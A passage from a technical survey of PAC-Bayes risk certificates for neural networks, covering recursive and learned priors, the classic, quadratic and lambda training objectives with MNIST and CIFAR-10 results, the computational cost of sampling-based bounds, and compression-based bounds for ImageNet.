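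More stages would probably have tightened the bound only slightly at γ = ½. E_t had settled at about 7.4% by the last two stages, and if it stays there, the recursion converges to twice that, or 14.8%. About ten points of this are the predictor's actual error, and the other five are slack. A different γ might give a tighter bound, but choosing it using the data that evaluate the stage would require a union bound over a list of values. Wu and colleagues left the choice of γ and other ways of dividing the data to future work.

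All the errors in the table are high for these tasks. Four years earlier, Dziugaite and colleagues had used an ordinary split and a similar network to certify an error of at most 3.1% on MNIST, about a fifth of the best recursive certificate. The gap is probably due to how the priors were trained. Wu and colleagues trained their split prior by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound relative to a blind prior, which kept it close to a random initialisation, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues ran plain SGD on the prefix. In Wu and colleagues' same experiments, the reference classifier for the excess loss, trained normally on half of MNIST, had an error of 2.6% on the other half and a certificate of 2.9%.

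The table is therefore evidence that the recursion improves on a single split under the same training procedure, but not that it beats the best use of a single split. Testing that would require stages that start from a well-trained network. The advantage might then be small, because such a network leaves little error to remove, and Wu and colleagues expect excess losses to help most when the risk is not close to zero.

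The recursion may be more useful where data arrive in sequence and the chunks are given in advance. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the theorem for general losses and allows any suitable PAC-Bayes bound at each stage. It uses the result to certify actor-critics, which are reinforcement learning systems that train one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

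## 2019 to 2025: Training networks on PAC-Bayes objectives

Whatever the prior, the posterior also has to be trained, and the natural training loss is the bound itself. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used the bound's square-root form, which is loose at the low error rates that well-trained networks reach. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019) replaced it with two tighter forms. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then extended the method to convolutional networks and learned priors.

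### The classic, quadratic and lambda objectives

Write r and R for the empirical risk and the risk of the posterior, and c for the budget, so that the theorem reads kl(r‖R) ≤ c. Putting a simpler expression below kl(r‖R) and solving for R gives an explicit bound that a program can differentiate. The classic objective is the square-root form, R ≤ r + √(c/2), which follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(r‖R) ≥ 2(R − r)². A refined form of the inequality holds whenever r < R:

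kl(r‖R) ≥ (R − r)² / (2R).

The two forms differ only in the factor multiplying (R − r)², which is 2 in the first and 1/(2R) in the second. The second, refined form is therefore tighter exactly when R is below 1/4.

Combined with the theorem, it gives R − r ≤ √(2Rc). This is a quadratic inequality in √R, and solving it gives the quadratic objective:

R ≤ ( √(r + c/2) + √(c/2) )².

With no training errors, this bound equals 2c. At c = 0.01, it is 2.0%, compared with 7.1% for the classic form and 1.0% for exact inversion.

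The lambda objective starts from the same inequality, R − r ≤ √(2Rc). For any λ > 0, the right-hand side is at most λR/2 + c/λ. Collecting the terms in R gives, for λ between 0 and 2,

R ≤ r/(1 − λ/2) + c/( λ(1 − λ/2) ).

Niklas Thiemann and colleagues published this bound in 2017 and used it to train support vector machines. It holds for all λ at once, so training can adjust λ without a union bound. With the best λ it equals the quadratic bound, so any difference between the two in practice comes from the optimisation.

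The objectives also trade loss against divergence at different rates. The rate is the rise in r that cancels out a small fall in c, per unit of c. It is 1/√(8c) for the classic objective, ½(1 + √(1 + 2r/c)) for the quadratic one and 1/λ for the lambda one. With a random prior, typical values are r = 0.016 and c = 0.1, which put all three rates close to 1 if λ is 1. With a learned prior, r might be 0.06 and c 0.0005. The classic rate is then about 16 and the quadratic rate about 8, but the lambda rate stays at 1 unless λ falls.

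### Details of the training

Cross-entropy is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct label. To keep it between 0 and 1, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.00001, raised any lower probability to that minimum, and divided the loss by ln(100,000), about 11.5. They found that minimum probabilities above 0.01 distorted the loss.

This surrogate is usually smaller than the error rate. If a network misclassifies an example and gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the surrogate loss is only 0.2. A bound on the surrogate therefore doesn't limit the error rate, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed a separate certificate for errors after training, using the 2017 method of sampling and exact inversion. Their certificates hold with probability 96.5%.

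As in 2017, the posterior is Gaussian and is optimised with noisy gradient steps. Each standard deviation is written as ln(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for any ρ. Optimisation now starts at the prior, whereas in 2017 it started at weights already trained with SGD. The divergence between posterior and prior is therefore zero at first and grows only if moving away from the prior lowers the objective.

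A learned prior is centred on the weights found by ordinary training on part of the data, usually half. This stage overfits easily, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. They did not need dropout for the posterior. Training a posterior for 1,000 passes through the data did not noticeably worsen the test error or the certificate, presumably because the KL term discourages overfitting. Replacing the Gaussians with Laplace distributions made no consistent difference.

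### Bayes by Backprop

The method resembles Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues published in 2015. They wanted a Gaussian Q close to the Bayesian posterior. Minimising the divergence between the two is equivalent to minimising the expected negative log-likelihood of the data plus KL(Q‖P), which leads to the objective

r + η·KL(Q‖P)/n.

The Bayesian argument gives η = 1, but Blundell and colleagues tuned η on validation data, and small values usually gave lower test error.

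For a fixed λ, minimising the lambda objective is the same as minimising the Bayes by Backprop objective with η = 1/λ, which is always above ½ because λ must be below 2. Smaller values of η can still produce a good classifier, but they don't correspond to minimising the lambda bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried values of η from 0.00001 to 0.1, and 0.1, the largest, always gave the best certificate. Their comparison therefore probably understates how good a certificate Bayes by Backprop can give.

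### Certificates on MNIST

The next table gives the results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on ten-class MNIST, for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The learned prior used half of the 60,000 training images.

| Prior | Objective | Test error, stochastic | Empirical risk | KL/n | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Quadratic | 5.13% | 5.35% | 0.1039 | 21.65% |
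| Random | Lambda | 3.97% | 4.30% | 0.1256 | 22.02% |
| Random | Classic | 8.69% | 9.32% | 0.0622 | 22.77% |
| Random | Bayes by Backprop | 1.54% | 1.20% | 0.3948 | 36.45% |
| Learned | Quadratic | 1.04% | 1.27% | 0.0001 | 1.55% |
| Learned | Lambda | 1.06% | 1.23% | 0.0010 | 1.86% |
| Learned | Classic | 1.23% | 1.39% | 0.0000 | 1.66% |
| Learned | Bayes by Backprop | 1.04% | 0.42% | 0.0398 | 5.38% |

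The choice of prior matters far more than the choice among the three PAC-Bayes objectives. With the quadratic objective, learning the prior reduces the divergence from about 6,200 nats to less than 10, and the certificate from 21.65% to 1.55%. The centre of the learned prior has a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final stochastic predictor, so nearly all the learning happens during the training of the prior, as in the experiments of Dziugaite and colleagues.

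A fully connected network with the learned prior and the quadratic objective had a test error of 2.02% and a certificate of 2.79%, slightly below the 3.1% of Dziugaite and colleagues.

In the first results for the new objectives, Rivasplata and colleagues (2019) reported a test error of 1.4% and a bound of 2.3% on MNIST for a fully connected network with a random prior. Such a bound requires a divergence of only about 100 nats. For a similar network with a random prior, the 2021 paper reports a divergence of about 8,300 nats, a test error of 9.2% and a bound of 31.6%. The 2019 figures are doubtful because neither paper explains the discrepancy, and two later groups' best random-prior bounds on MNIST were 13% and 31%.

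### Certificates on CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10, always with learned priors. The results below are for the 15-layer network, which has about 13 million weights. Its prior was learned from 70% of the 50,000 training images.

| Objective | Test error, stochastic | Empirical risk | KL/n | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
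| Quadratic | 14.63% | 15.13% | 0.0028 | 18.06% |
| Lambda | 14.37% | 14.77% | 0.0133 | 21.21% |
| Classic | 14.75% | 15.48% | 0.0003 | 16.67% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 14.13% | 9.47% | 0.4795 | 55.72% |

Ordinary training on nearly all the data gave a test error of 14.13%, compared with 14.90% for the centre of the prior. The posterior again improved little on the prior. The improvement was larger when the prior was worse. For the 9-layer network with half of the data used for the prior, the lambda objective lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%.

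The classic objective gives the best certificate here, although its bound is the loosest of the three at low risk. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classic form is tighter when the risk exceeds 1/4, but this network's risk is only about 15%. A better explanation is that, when the complexity term is small, the classic objective penalises added divergence more than the other two do, which keeps the posterior closest to the prior. The quadratic objective lowered the empirical risk by a further 0.35 points, too little to offset the extra divergence. The high divergence under the lambda objective suggests that λ stayed well above its best value, which would be about 0.3 or less here.

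The printed certificates for learned priors seem to be slightly too low. With 15,000 CIFAR-10 images left for the bound and δ = 0.025, an empirical risk of 15.48% gives a certificate of at least 16.8% even if the posterior equals the prior, but the paper prints 16.67%. The printed values generally match a calculation that divides by the full training set instead of the images left for the bound, which means 50,000 instead of 15,000 on CIFAR-10 and 60,000 instead of 30,000 on MNIST. If the KL/n columns use the same divisor, the CIFAR-10 certificates should be about 20.6% for the quadratic objective and 17.6% for the classic one, and the best MNIST certificate should be about 1.7%. The certificates are still informative, and the classic objective still gives a better one than the quadratic on CIFAR-10.

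### Down-weighting the KL term

With a random prior, the KL term dominates training and keeps the posterior close to its starting point. Researchers commonly reduce this effect by multiplying the KL term by a small factor during training. The certificate remains valid because its calculation uses the full KL term.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried this on the MNIST convolutional network, though their paper gives the factor as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another. With a random prior and the quadratic objective, the test error fell from 5.13% to 3.05%, but the divergence doubled and the certificate rose from 21.65% to 28.24%. With a learned prior, the test error barely changed, from 1.04% to 1.01%, while the certificate rose from 1.55% to 2.96%.

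A milder reduction can also improve the certificate, because the surrogate understates the error rate. In the quadratic row for the random prior, the surrogate loss is 0.0157 and the error rate 0.0535, so removing one point of error lowers the surrogate by only about 0.3 points. Under the quadratic objective, the surrogate must fall by 1.07 for each unit added to the budget to offset the increase. Under the exact certificate on errors, it needs to fall by only about 0.19. By this estimate, the training objective penalised divergence almost six times too heavily.

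### Training on the error rate itself

Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, avoided this mismatch by training on the error rate directly. This is possible because the error probability of a stochastic network changes smoothly with the means and variances of its weights, even though the error count of a single sampled network has zero gradient almost everywhere. In an earlier paper, *Wide stochastic networks* (2021), they had used the fact that the output of a very wide network is approximately Gaussian, but that method was limited to one hidden layer and would have required too much computation for deep networks.

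The newer method samples the weights of the hidden layers but not the last layer. Once the hidden layers are fixed, each class score is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by known numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian with a known mean and variance. For two classes, the probability of an error has an explicit formula in terms of the standard Gaussian distribution. For more classes, the program draws the scores of the wrong classes, takes the highest and computes the probability that the correct class scores below it. This gives unbiased estimates of both the error probability and its gradient.

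Clerico and colleagues also minimised the exact certificate instead of a closed-form approximation. Differentiating the equation kl(r‖b) = c gives the slopes of the certificate b:

slope in c = 1/D,

slope in r = [ ln(b/r) + ln( (1 − r)/(1 − b) ) ] / D,

where D = (1 − r)/(1 − b) − r/b. A program that can compute b can therefore compute its gradient as well.

The next table compares their best certificates with those that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues printed for nearly identical architectures.

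| Data set and network | Data used for the prior | Certificate, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Certificate, Clerico and colleagues | Test error, Clerico and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 4 layers | none | 21.65% | 13.48% | 2.72% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 50% | 1.55% | 1.44% | 1.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 29.01% | 20.66% | 19.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 19.54% | 18.55% | 17.36% |
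| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 16.67% | 15.95% | 14.70% |

With learned priors, the improvement is probably larger than it looks, since Clerico and colleagues divided by the correct number of examples.

Only part of the improvement comes from the new method. When Clerico and colleagues reran the standard surrogate training on MNIST with a random prior and a wider range of settings, including half the usual weight on the KL term, the quadratic objective gave a bound of 15.9% instead of 21.65%. Minimising the exact certificate with the same surrogate lowered the bound to 15.0%. Training on the error rate lowered it further, to between 13.5% and 14.5%, depending on the objective.

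On CIFAR-10 the improvement comes almost entirely from better priors. Clerico and colleagues trained the prior's variances as well as its means, for up to 2,000 passes through the data. Training the prior with a dropout rate of 10% also lowered the 9-layer network's certificate from 23.8% to 20.7%.

Training the posterior then contributed very little. In the 15-layer network whose prior was trained on 70% of the data, it lowered the error on the remaining images from 14.43% to 14.30%, with a divergence of 1.3 nats from the prior. Using the prior as the posterior would have given a certificate of about 16.0% instead of 15.95%.

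In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) used the code from the 2021 paper with a better architecture, ResNet18, and lowered the CIFAR-10 certificate to 14.0%, with a test error of 11.3%. They learned the prior from 60% or 70% of their training data, and the divergence was again tiny, at 1.6 nats. They needed this predictor as a step towards certifying an ordinary ResNet18, which had a test error of 5.8%.

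### The closed forms of 2025

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, set learned priors aside. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 these priors reduce the method to an ordinary train–test split with extra machinery. They worked on the objectives instead and derived two new closed forms from Maurer's version of the theorem. One tightens the refined Pinsker inequality to

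kl(r‖R) ≥ (R − r)² / ( 2R(1 − r) ),

which replaces c with (1 − r)c in the quadratic bound. The other improves a 2013 bound by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin:

R ≤ r + c + √(2rc).

Expanding the square in the quadratic bound gives r + c + √(2rc + c²), so the new bound is always tighter. The proofs fix r and show that the gap between kl(r‖R) and its lower bound is zero at R = r and never shrinks as R increases. These are the bounds for four combinations of empirical risk and budget.

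| Empirical risk | Budget c | Exact | Classic | Quadratic | Tighter Pinsker | Improved Tolstikhin–Seldin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.01 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 15.1% | 24.4% | 23.8% | 23.4% | 18.3% |
| 15% | 0.01 | 20.5% | 22.1% | 21.6% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 74.5% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 77.6% | 89.5% |

No closed form is best everywhere, but the final certificate uses exact inversion whichever one is used for training. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that a closed form therefore affects the result only through its gradient, specifically through the relative weights it gives to the empirical risk and the KL term. They also derive the gradient of the exact certificate, an idea they trace to a 2009 paper by Pascal Germain and colleagues. They say that recent work seems to have overlooked it, although Clerico and colleagues had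 already trained networks with it.

They corrected for the surrogate loss by multiplying its gradient by the current ratio of error rate to surrogate loss, since the two were roughly proportional during training. These are their certificates for a fully connected network on MNIST with random priors.

| Training | Quadratic | Improved Tolstikhin–Seldin | Exact gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain surrogate | 42.5% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
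| Surrogate corrected to track errors | 34.5% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| Corrected, with KL weight tuned | 31.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

With the plain surrogate, the exact gradient does worse than the improved Tolstikhin–Seldin form, which underweights the KL term and so happens to offset the surrogate's bias. Once the surrogate is corrected, the exact gradient does best. Tuning the KL weight removes these differences in performance. García-Pérez and colleagues had predicted this, because the right weight can align the gradient of one objective with that of another. The best weight can be above or below 1.

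The practical gain over earlier work is small. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained 31.6% for the same architecture with the quadratic objective, so much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing against a weak baseline of 42.5%.

The exact gradient helped more on CIFAR-10, again with random priors. For a four-layer convolutional network with 9,946 weights, the certificate was 84% with the quadratic objective and 74% with the exact gradient. For a five-layer network, training with either closed form left the posterior at the prior, and the certificate was above 90%, the error of random guessing. The exact gradient gave a certificate of 76%. A likely reason is that the quadratic form is too loose at high error rates. In the last row of the table of bounds, it gives 90% for an error of 60% and a budget of 0.05, so a posterior that has learned something can get a bound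 no better than guessing.

With larger networks, even training with the exact gradient left the posterior at the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights even when the network effectively uses far fewer dimensions.

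## 2017 to 2026: What it costs to compute a bound

Computing a certificate can involve training the prior, optimising the posterior, measuring the posterior's error on the training data, and repeating all this for other settings. In 2017 optimising the posterior took the most computation. It now takes little because it uses mini-batches, and nearly all the arithmetic in the usual procedure goes into measuring the posterior's error.

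### Optimising the posterior

Dziugaite and Roy first trained each network with 20 passes through 55,000 images, which takes 1.1 million example gradients (one gradient for one image). Their search for the posterior then took 200,000 steps, each using all 55,000 images, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁰ example gradients. This is 10,000 times as many as the original training. For random labels, they trained with 120 passes and searched for 500,000 steps, and the search took 2.75 × 10¹⁰ example gradients.

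The search used only full batches of 55,000 images, which was probably wasteful. The gradient is random because of both the choice of images and the noise in the weights, and a full batch removes only the randomness from choosing images. All the images in a step share one draw of the weight noise, so a larger batch does not reduce the randomness from that noise.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used batches of 250 images and made 100 passes each for the prior and the posterior, although training usually converged after about 70. With half of MNIST used for the prior, this required 3 million example gradients for the prior and 6 million for the posterior. The posterior search took about 1,800 times less computation than in 2017. Every weight has a mean and a scale, so the program stores and updates twice as many numbers as in ordinary training, but each step runs only one sampled network.

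The table compares the two procedures. Its last row counts a gradient as three forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

| Stage | 2017, random prior | 2021, prior from half of MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, or training the prior | 1.1 million gradients | 3 million gradients |
| Optimising the posterior | 11 billion gradients | 6 million gradients |
| Measuring the training error | 8.3 billion forward passes | 4.5 billion forward passes |
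| Measurement as a share of the total | 20% | 99% |

### Measuring the posterior's training error

For most networks r(Q) has no formula, so later work has kept the 2017 method of averaging the error rates of m sampled weight vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, the sampled average r̂ satisfies

kl( r̂ ‖ r(Q) ) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / m,

which gives an upper limit to use in place of r(Q) in the PAC-Bayes bound. The procedure is expensive because each of the m networks has to classify every training image, and 150,000 networks on 55,000 images make about 8 × 10⁹ forward passes.

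In the next table, slack is the amount that the sampling step adds to a measured error of 2.8% when δ′ = 0.01. The last column gives the resulting certificate for a budget of 0.094, which is the budget of the 2017 network with one hidden layer of 600 units. With no sampling error, the certificate would be 16.1%.

| Networks sampled, m | Forward passes | Slack, percentage points | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
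| 100 | 5.5 million | 8.9 | 29.8% |
| 1,000 | 55 million | 2.0 | 19.7% |
| 10,000 | 550 million | 0.6 | 17.2% |
| 150,000 | 8.3 billion | 0.14 | 16.4% |

For a loose certificate, 10,000 draws are nearly enough, but the tighter certificates from learned priors need more. At an empirical error of 1.27%, 1,000 draws would raise the limit on r(Q) to 2.8%, well above the full certificate of 1.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported. They used 150,000 draws, the same number as in 2017, and so did García-Pérez and colleagues in 2025.

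*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025), which certifies networks made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned ones, used only 1,000 draws and a simpler correction, Hoeffding's inequality, in its more precise evaluation. With δ′ = 0.01, that inequality adds 4.8 percentage points at any error rate, whereas the kl form adds 2.0 at an error of 2.8%. The certificates stayed non-vacuous on all five tasks where the method had succeeded, but a correction of this size would be larger than the MNIST certificates above.

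### Getting the same precision from fewer passes

The error rates of the sampled networks vary much less than the kl correction allows for. Clerico and colleagues measured the test error of 1,000 networks drawn from an MNIST posterior and found a mean of 3.40% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, so the standard error of the mean is only 0.006 points. The kl correction is hundreds of times larger because it has to hold for any distribution of error rates with the same mean, including one in which a few networks misclassify every image.

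Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil's 2009 empirical Bernstein bound also uses the measured variance. With a standard deviation of 0.19 points and the same δ′, it gives a slack of about 0.13 points from 10,000 draws. The kl correction takes 150,000 draws, and so fifteen times the computing, to reach the same slack.

Changing how the draws are used saves more computation. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026), a paper on deciding whether to adapt a model to new data, warns against counting each network's result on each example as a separate trial. If K networks each classify all n examples, there are only K independent trials, because a network's results all depend on the same weights.

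If each image gets its own freshly sampled weights, however, each result is an independent trial. The average over images is still an unbiased estimate of r(Q), and the kl correction still holds when the images have different error probabilities. Three passes through 55,000 images then give 165,000 independent trials, so the slack is about the same as with 150,000 full passes.

Using fresh random weights for each image takes little computation in a fully connected network. For a given input to a layer, the sums that enter its units are independent Gaussians with known means and variances, so the program can draw 600 sums instead of several hundred thousand weights. Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *Differentiable PAC–Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks*, use this method, called local reparameterisation, to reduce computation during training. The method is not exact for convolutional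 layers, because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. For those layers, the program would have to draw a full set of weights per image, which still takes far less computation than 150,000 passes.

### Averaging over the weights exactly

Another approach is to compute part of the average with a formula. The Gaussian approximation in *Wide stochastic networks* covers the whole output, but is hard to extend beyond one hidden layer because the units in deeper layers are not independent.

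Biggs and Guedj average over the final layer only. Their networks separate two classes by the sign of w·a, where a is the output of the last hidden layer and the final weights w are Gaussian with mean μ and unit variance. For a fixed a, the average prediction is

erf( μ·a / (√2·‖a‖) ),

where erf, the error function, runs smoothly from −1 to 1. The program samples the hidden layers T times and averages this expression. Besides having a useful gradient, the result never varies more than the average of T sampled signs. The reduction in variance is at most (1 − erf(‖μ‖/√2)²)/T, which is 0.53/T when μ has length 1 but only 0.005/T when it has length 3. The method therefore helps most early in training, while μ is short.

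Clerico and colleagues extended the idea to many classes, with a little sampling at the last layer. Averaging 100 draws of the class scores per image takes little computation because the hidden layers run only once. They also reported much faster training when they wrote each standard deviation as |ρ|^(3/2) instead of an exponential function of ρ.

The final certificate again used 150,000 draws of the whole network. Averaging over the last layer would not have reduced the number of draws needed, because the kl correction depends only on the sampled mean and on m. Lower variance would help only with a correction that takes variance into account.

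*Dichotomize and Generalize* (Letarte, Germain and colleagues, 2019) removed the sampling for networks in which every unit outputs +1 or −1. A hidden layer of d such units has 2^d possible output patterns. For Gaussian weights, the probability of each pattern and the average prediction that follows from it both have formulas, so the exact average is a sum over the patterns. The sum has 1,024 terms for 10 units and about 10³⁰ for 100 units, in which case Letarte and colleagues sample patterns instead.

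Depth also causes a problem, because the number of combinations multiplies from layer to layer. Letarte and colleagues avoid this by treating the network as a tree, in which each unit has its own copy of everything below it. Each layer then has a separate sum, but the KL divergence counts every copy, so with three hidden layers of 100 units it counts the first layer's weights 10,000 times. Biggs and Guedj found that this makes training strongly favour shallow networks. Their version samples the patterns layer by layer and needs no copies. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (2021) keeps the calculation exact for narrow networks by passing the probabilities of the patterns from one layer to the next.

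Bounds on a single network drawn from the posterior Q don't require averaging over Q. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) lists this as an advantage of its bounds.

### The normalising constant of a Gibbs posterior

With Gaussian priors and posteriors, at least the KL divergence has a formula. The Gibbs posteriors of the 2018 experiments with private priors lack even that. For a Gibbs posterior Q with inverse temperature τ, relative to a prior P,

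KL(Q‖P) = −τ·r(Q) − ln Z,

where r is here the surrogate loss and Z is the average of exp(−τ·r(w)) over weights drawn from P.

Dziugaite and Roy had trouble with both terms. At large τ the sampler tends to overestimate r(Q), which would make the divergence look too small and could invalidate the bound. They therefore replaced −τ·r(Q) with zero, which is safe but discards a reduction that grows with τ.

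They estimated ln Z by drawing N weight vectors from the prior, averaging exp(−τ·r(w)) and taking the logarithm. The average is an unbiased estimate of Z, so by Markov's inequality it is at least e^a times Z with probability at most e^(−a). The resulting estimate of the divergence is therefore very unlikely to be much too low. But it can be far too high, because Z depends mostly on rare weight vectors with very low loss, and the sample will usually contain none of them.

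The estimate of −ln Z lies between τ·r_min and τ·r_min + ln N, where r_min is the lowest loss in the sample. For the 100,000 draws that Dziugaite and Roy used on MNIST, ln N is only 11.5, so the estimate is roughly τ times the lowest loss found. It grows in proportion to τ even if the true divergence hardly changes, and the error then grows with it.

This may explain most of the looseness in Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST results. If the lowest sampled loss was 0.35 and the training error equalled the test error, the certificates would be 35% at τ = 30,000 and 62% at τ = 100,000. The reported certificates were 35% and 65%.

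More draws would not have helped much, because the weights that matter have a prior probability of very roughly e^(−KL) and finding them therefore takes about e^KL draws. That is feasible for a divergence of 10 nats but not for 1,000. For this reason Dziugaite and Roy ran their main comparison on 50 synthetic examples and tried only four settings on MNIST. Training was feasible, at up to 1,000 passes through the data. The area formula that Maurer and colleagues used in 2025 avoids the problem by running the sampler at a series of temperatures, so it never has to find those weights by chance.

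### Searching over settings

Trying many settings hardly loosens the bound. The theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so settings that affect only the posterior, such as its learning rate, cost nothing statistically. Settings that change the prior need a union bound, which adds ln C to the KL divergence for C combinations. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that even 42 million combinations would add only

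ln(42,000,000) / 30,000 ≈ 0.0006

to the budget when 30,000 examples remain for the bound. The effect is small but visible on a very tight certificate. With an empirical error of 1.27% and a divergence of 10 nats, the certificate would rise from 1.7% to 1.9%.

Their actual grid was far smaller, with seven prior scales, five dropout rates, and three learning rates and two momentum values for each of the two training stages, or 1,260 combinations in all. A union bound over all of them would add 0.0002 to the budget. They chose settings by their certificates, so they needed no validation set. For ordinary training, they held out 2,400 images on MNIST and 2,500 on CIFAR-10.

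With 150,000 sampled networks for every combination, computing the bounds for the full MNIST grid would take 5.7 × 10¹² forward passes, compared with the equivalent of 3.4 × 10¹⁰ for all the training.

Clerico and colleagues reduced this computation by using only 10,000 draws to compare settings, because they found 150,000 "extremely time-consuming". They then recomputed the best result for each method with all 150,000. This works well because the comparison doesn't have to provide a guarantee. The final bound must use new draws, as *Certifying Whether to Adapt* stresses, because the sampling correction doesn't account for choosing the posterior that did best on those same draws.

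### Run times

Published run times are rare. García-Pérez and colleagues report that each of their runs took "a few minutes" on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics processor, but do not say whether this included the 150,000 draws. It could have, because the draws would take a minimum of about three minutes. Their fully connected MNIST network has about 836,000 weights, so evaluating all the draws on 60,000 images takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and the processor's peak rate in standard precision is about 8 × 10¹³ per second.

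At the same peak rate, the entire 2017 calculation for the network with one hidden layer of 600 units would take about eight minutes. These times are lower limits, since real programs rarely reach the peak rate.

Convolutional networks take more computation because they use each weight many times per image. The MNIST network of Clerico and colleagues has 1.2 million weights but needs 12 million multiplications per image. Evaluating it with 150,000 draws on 30,000 images would take at least 22 minutes, and repeating this for all 1,260 combinations of settings would take about 19 days.

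The standard procedure becomes impractical for much larger networks and data sets. ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet, needs about 4 billion multiplications per image, and the training set has 1.28 million images. Running 150,000 sampled versions of the network on every training image would take one such processor about seven months, even at its peak rate. Sampling new weights for each image would provide 1.28 million independent trials in a single pass.

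## 2019 to 2026: Compression, ImageNet and language models

A prior learned from part of the data gives a tight bound, but most of the learning then happens before the bound applies. The alternative is a prior that uses no data and gives more probability to networks with short descriptions. The bound can then use all n training examples, and it is tight if the trained network compresses well. This approach produced the first informative bounds for ImageNet and, later, for language models with up to 70 billion weights.

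### What a bit costs

Fix a code in advance, meaning a rule that turns strings of bits into networks. If the code describes network h in b bits, give h the prior probability

P(h) = m(b)·2^(−b) / Z,

where m is any probability distribution over lengths and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At most 2^b networks have a description of length b, so Z is at most 1. Now put the whole posterior on one network h. The KL divergence is then −ln P(h), which gives

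KL(Q‖P) ≤ b·ln 2 + ln( 1/m(b) ).

Each bit therefore adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The last term accounts for stating the length and is small. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, spread m evenly over all lengths up to 2^72 bits, which makes this term 50 nats. In later papers it is about 2 ln b.

The weights have to be rounded to finitely many values, because a distribution concentrated on a single point has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior. The advantage is that the predictor is one fixed network, so measuring its training error doesn't require drawing 150,000 weight vectors.

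One version of LeNet-5 has 431,000 weights and is trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. Storing it at 32 bits per weight takes 13.8 million bits, which is 9.6 million nats, or 159 nats per image. A limit of 0.1 nats per image allows only about 8,600 bits, just over one kilobyte (8,192 bits). The description must therefore shrink by a factor of 1,600 without ruining the network's accuracy.

### Pruning, quantisation and the first ImageNet bound

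Zhou and colleagues compressed this network with standard tools. They pruned it by setting all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, then rounded the remaining weights in each layer to one of 16 values. The resulting code takes up 8.1 KB and stores those values, the positions of the nonzero weights, and a four-bit label for each nonzero weight that records its value.

They shortened the effective description further by adding Gaussian noise to the nonzero weights, which hardly affected accuracy. The prior becomes a mixture of Gaussians centred on all the networks the code can describe. Several neighbouring centres now give probability to the same noisy weights, so the exact choice among them adds less to the description length. This is the same saving that Hinton and van Camp obtained by recovering the sender's random bits. The noise reduced the effective size to 6.23 KB but made the predictor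 stochastic again.

The resulting bound on the MNIST error was 46%. Nearly all of it comes from the size of the description, because 6.23 KB is 0.59 nats per image, which would give a bound of 44.6% even with no training errors. Without the noise, the bound would be at least 53%.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues pruned 67% of the weights of MobileNet, an architecture designed to be small enough for phones, and rounded the rest to 32 or 64 values per layer. The code took 452 KB, or effectively 350 KB with noise. The bound on the network's error was 96.5%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%. The bound fell to 89% when a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. The pruned network's error on validation images was 40%.

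These were the first non-vacuous guarantees for ImageNet, but they are barely informative. The description takes about 1.55 nats per image, and the noisy network misclassified 35% of its training images. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a sharp bound would need a network that has 10% training error and 30% test error and compresses to 30 KB. The exact inversion would then give a certificate of about 32%.

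A network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes cannot be compressed below about 20 KB, the space needed to store the labels themselves. Zhou and colleagues tested how random labels affect compression by training a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of them. They could prune half of the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they pruned more than half, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained on more random labels.

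### Training in a random subspace

Pruning a trained network is a wasteful way to get a short description, because the code has to record which weights survived. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead restricted training to networks that already had short descriptions. They wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + A·v,

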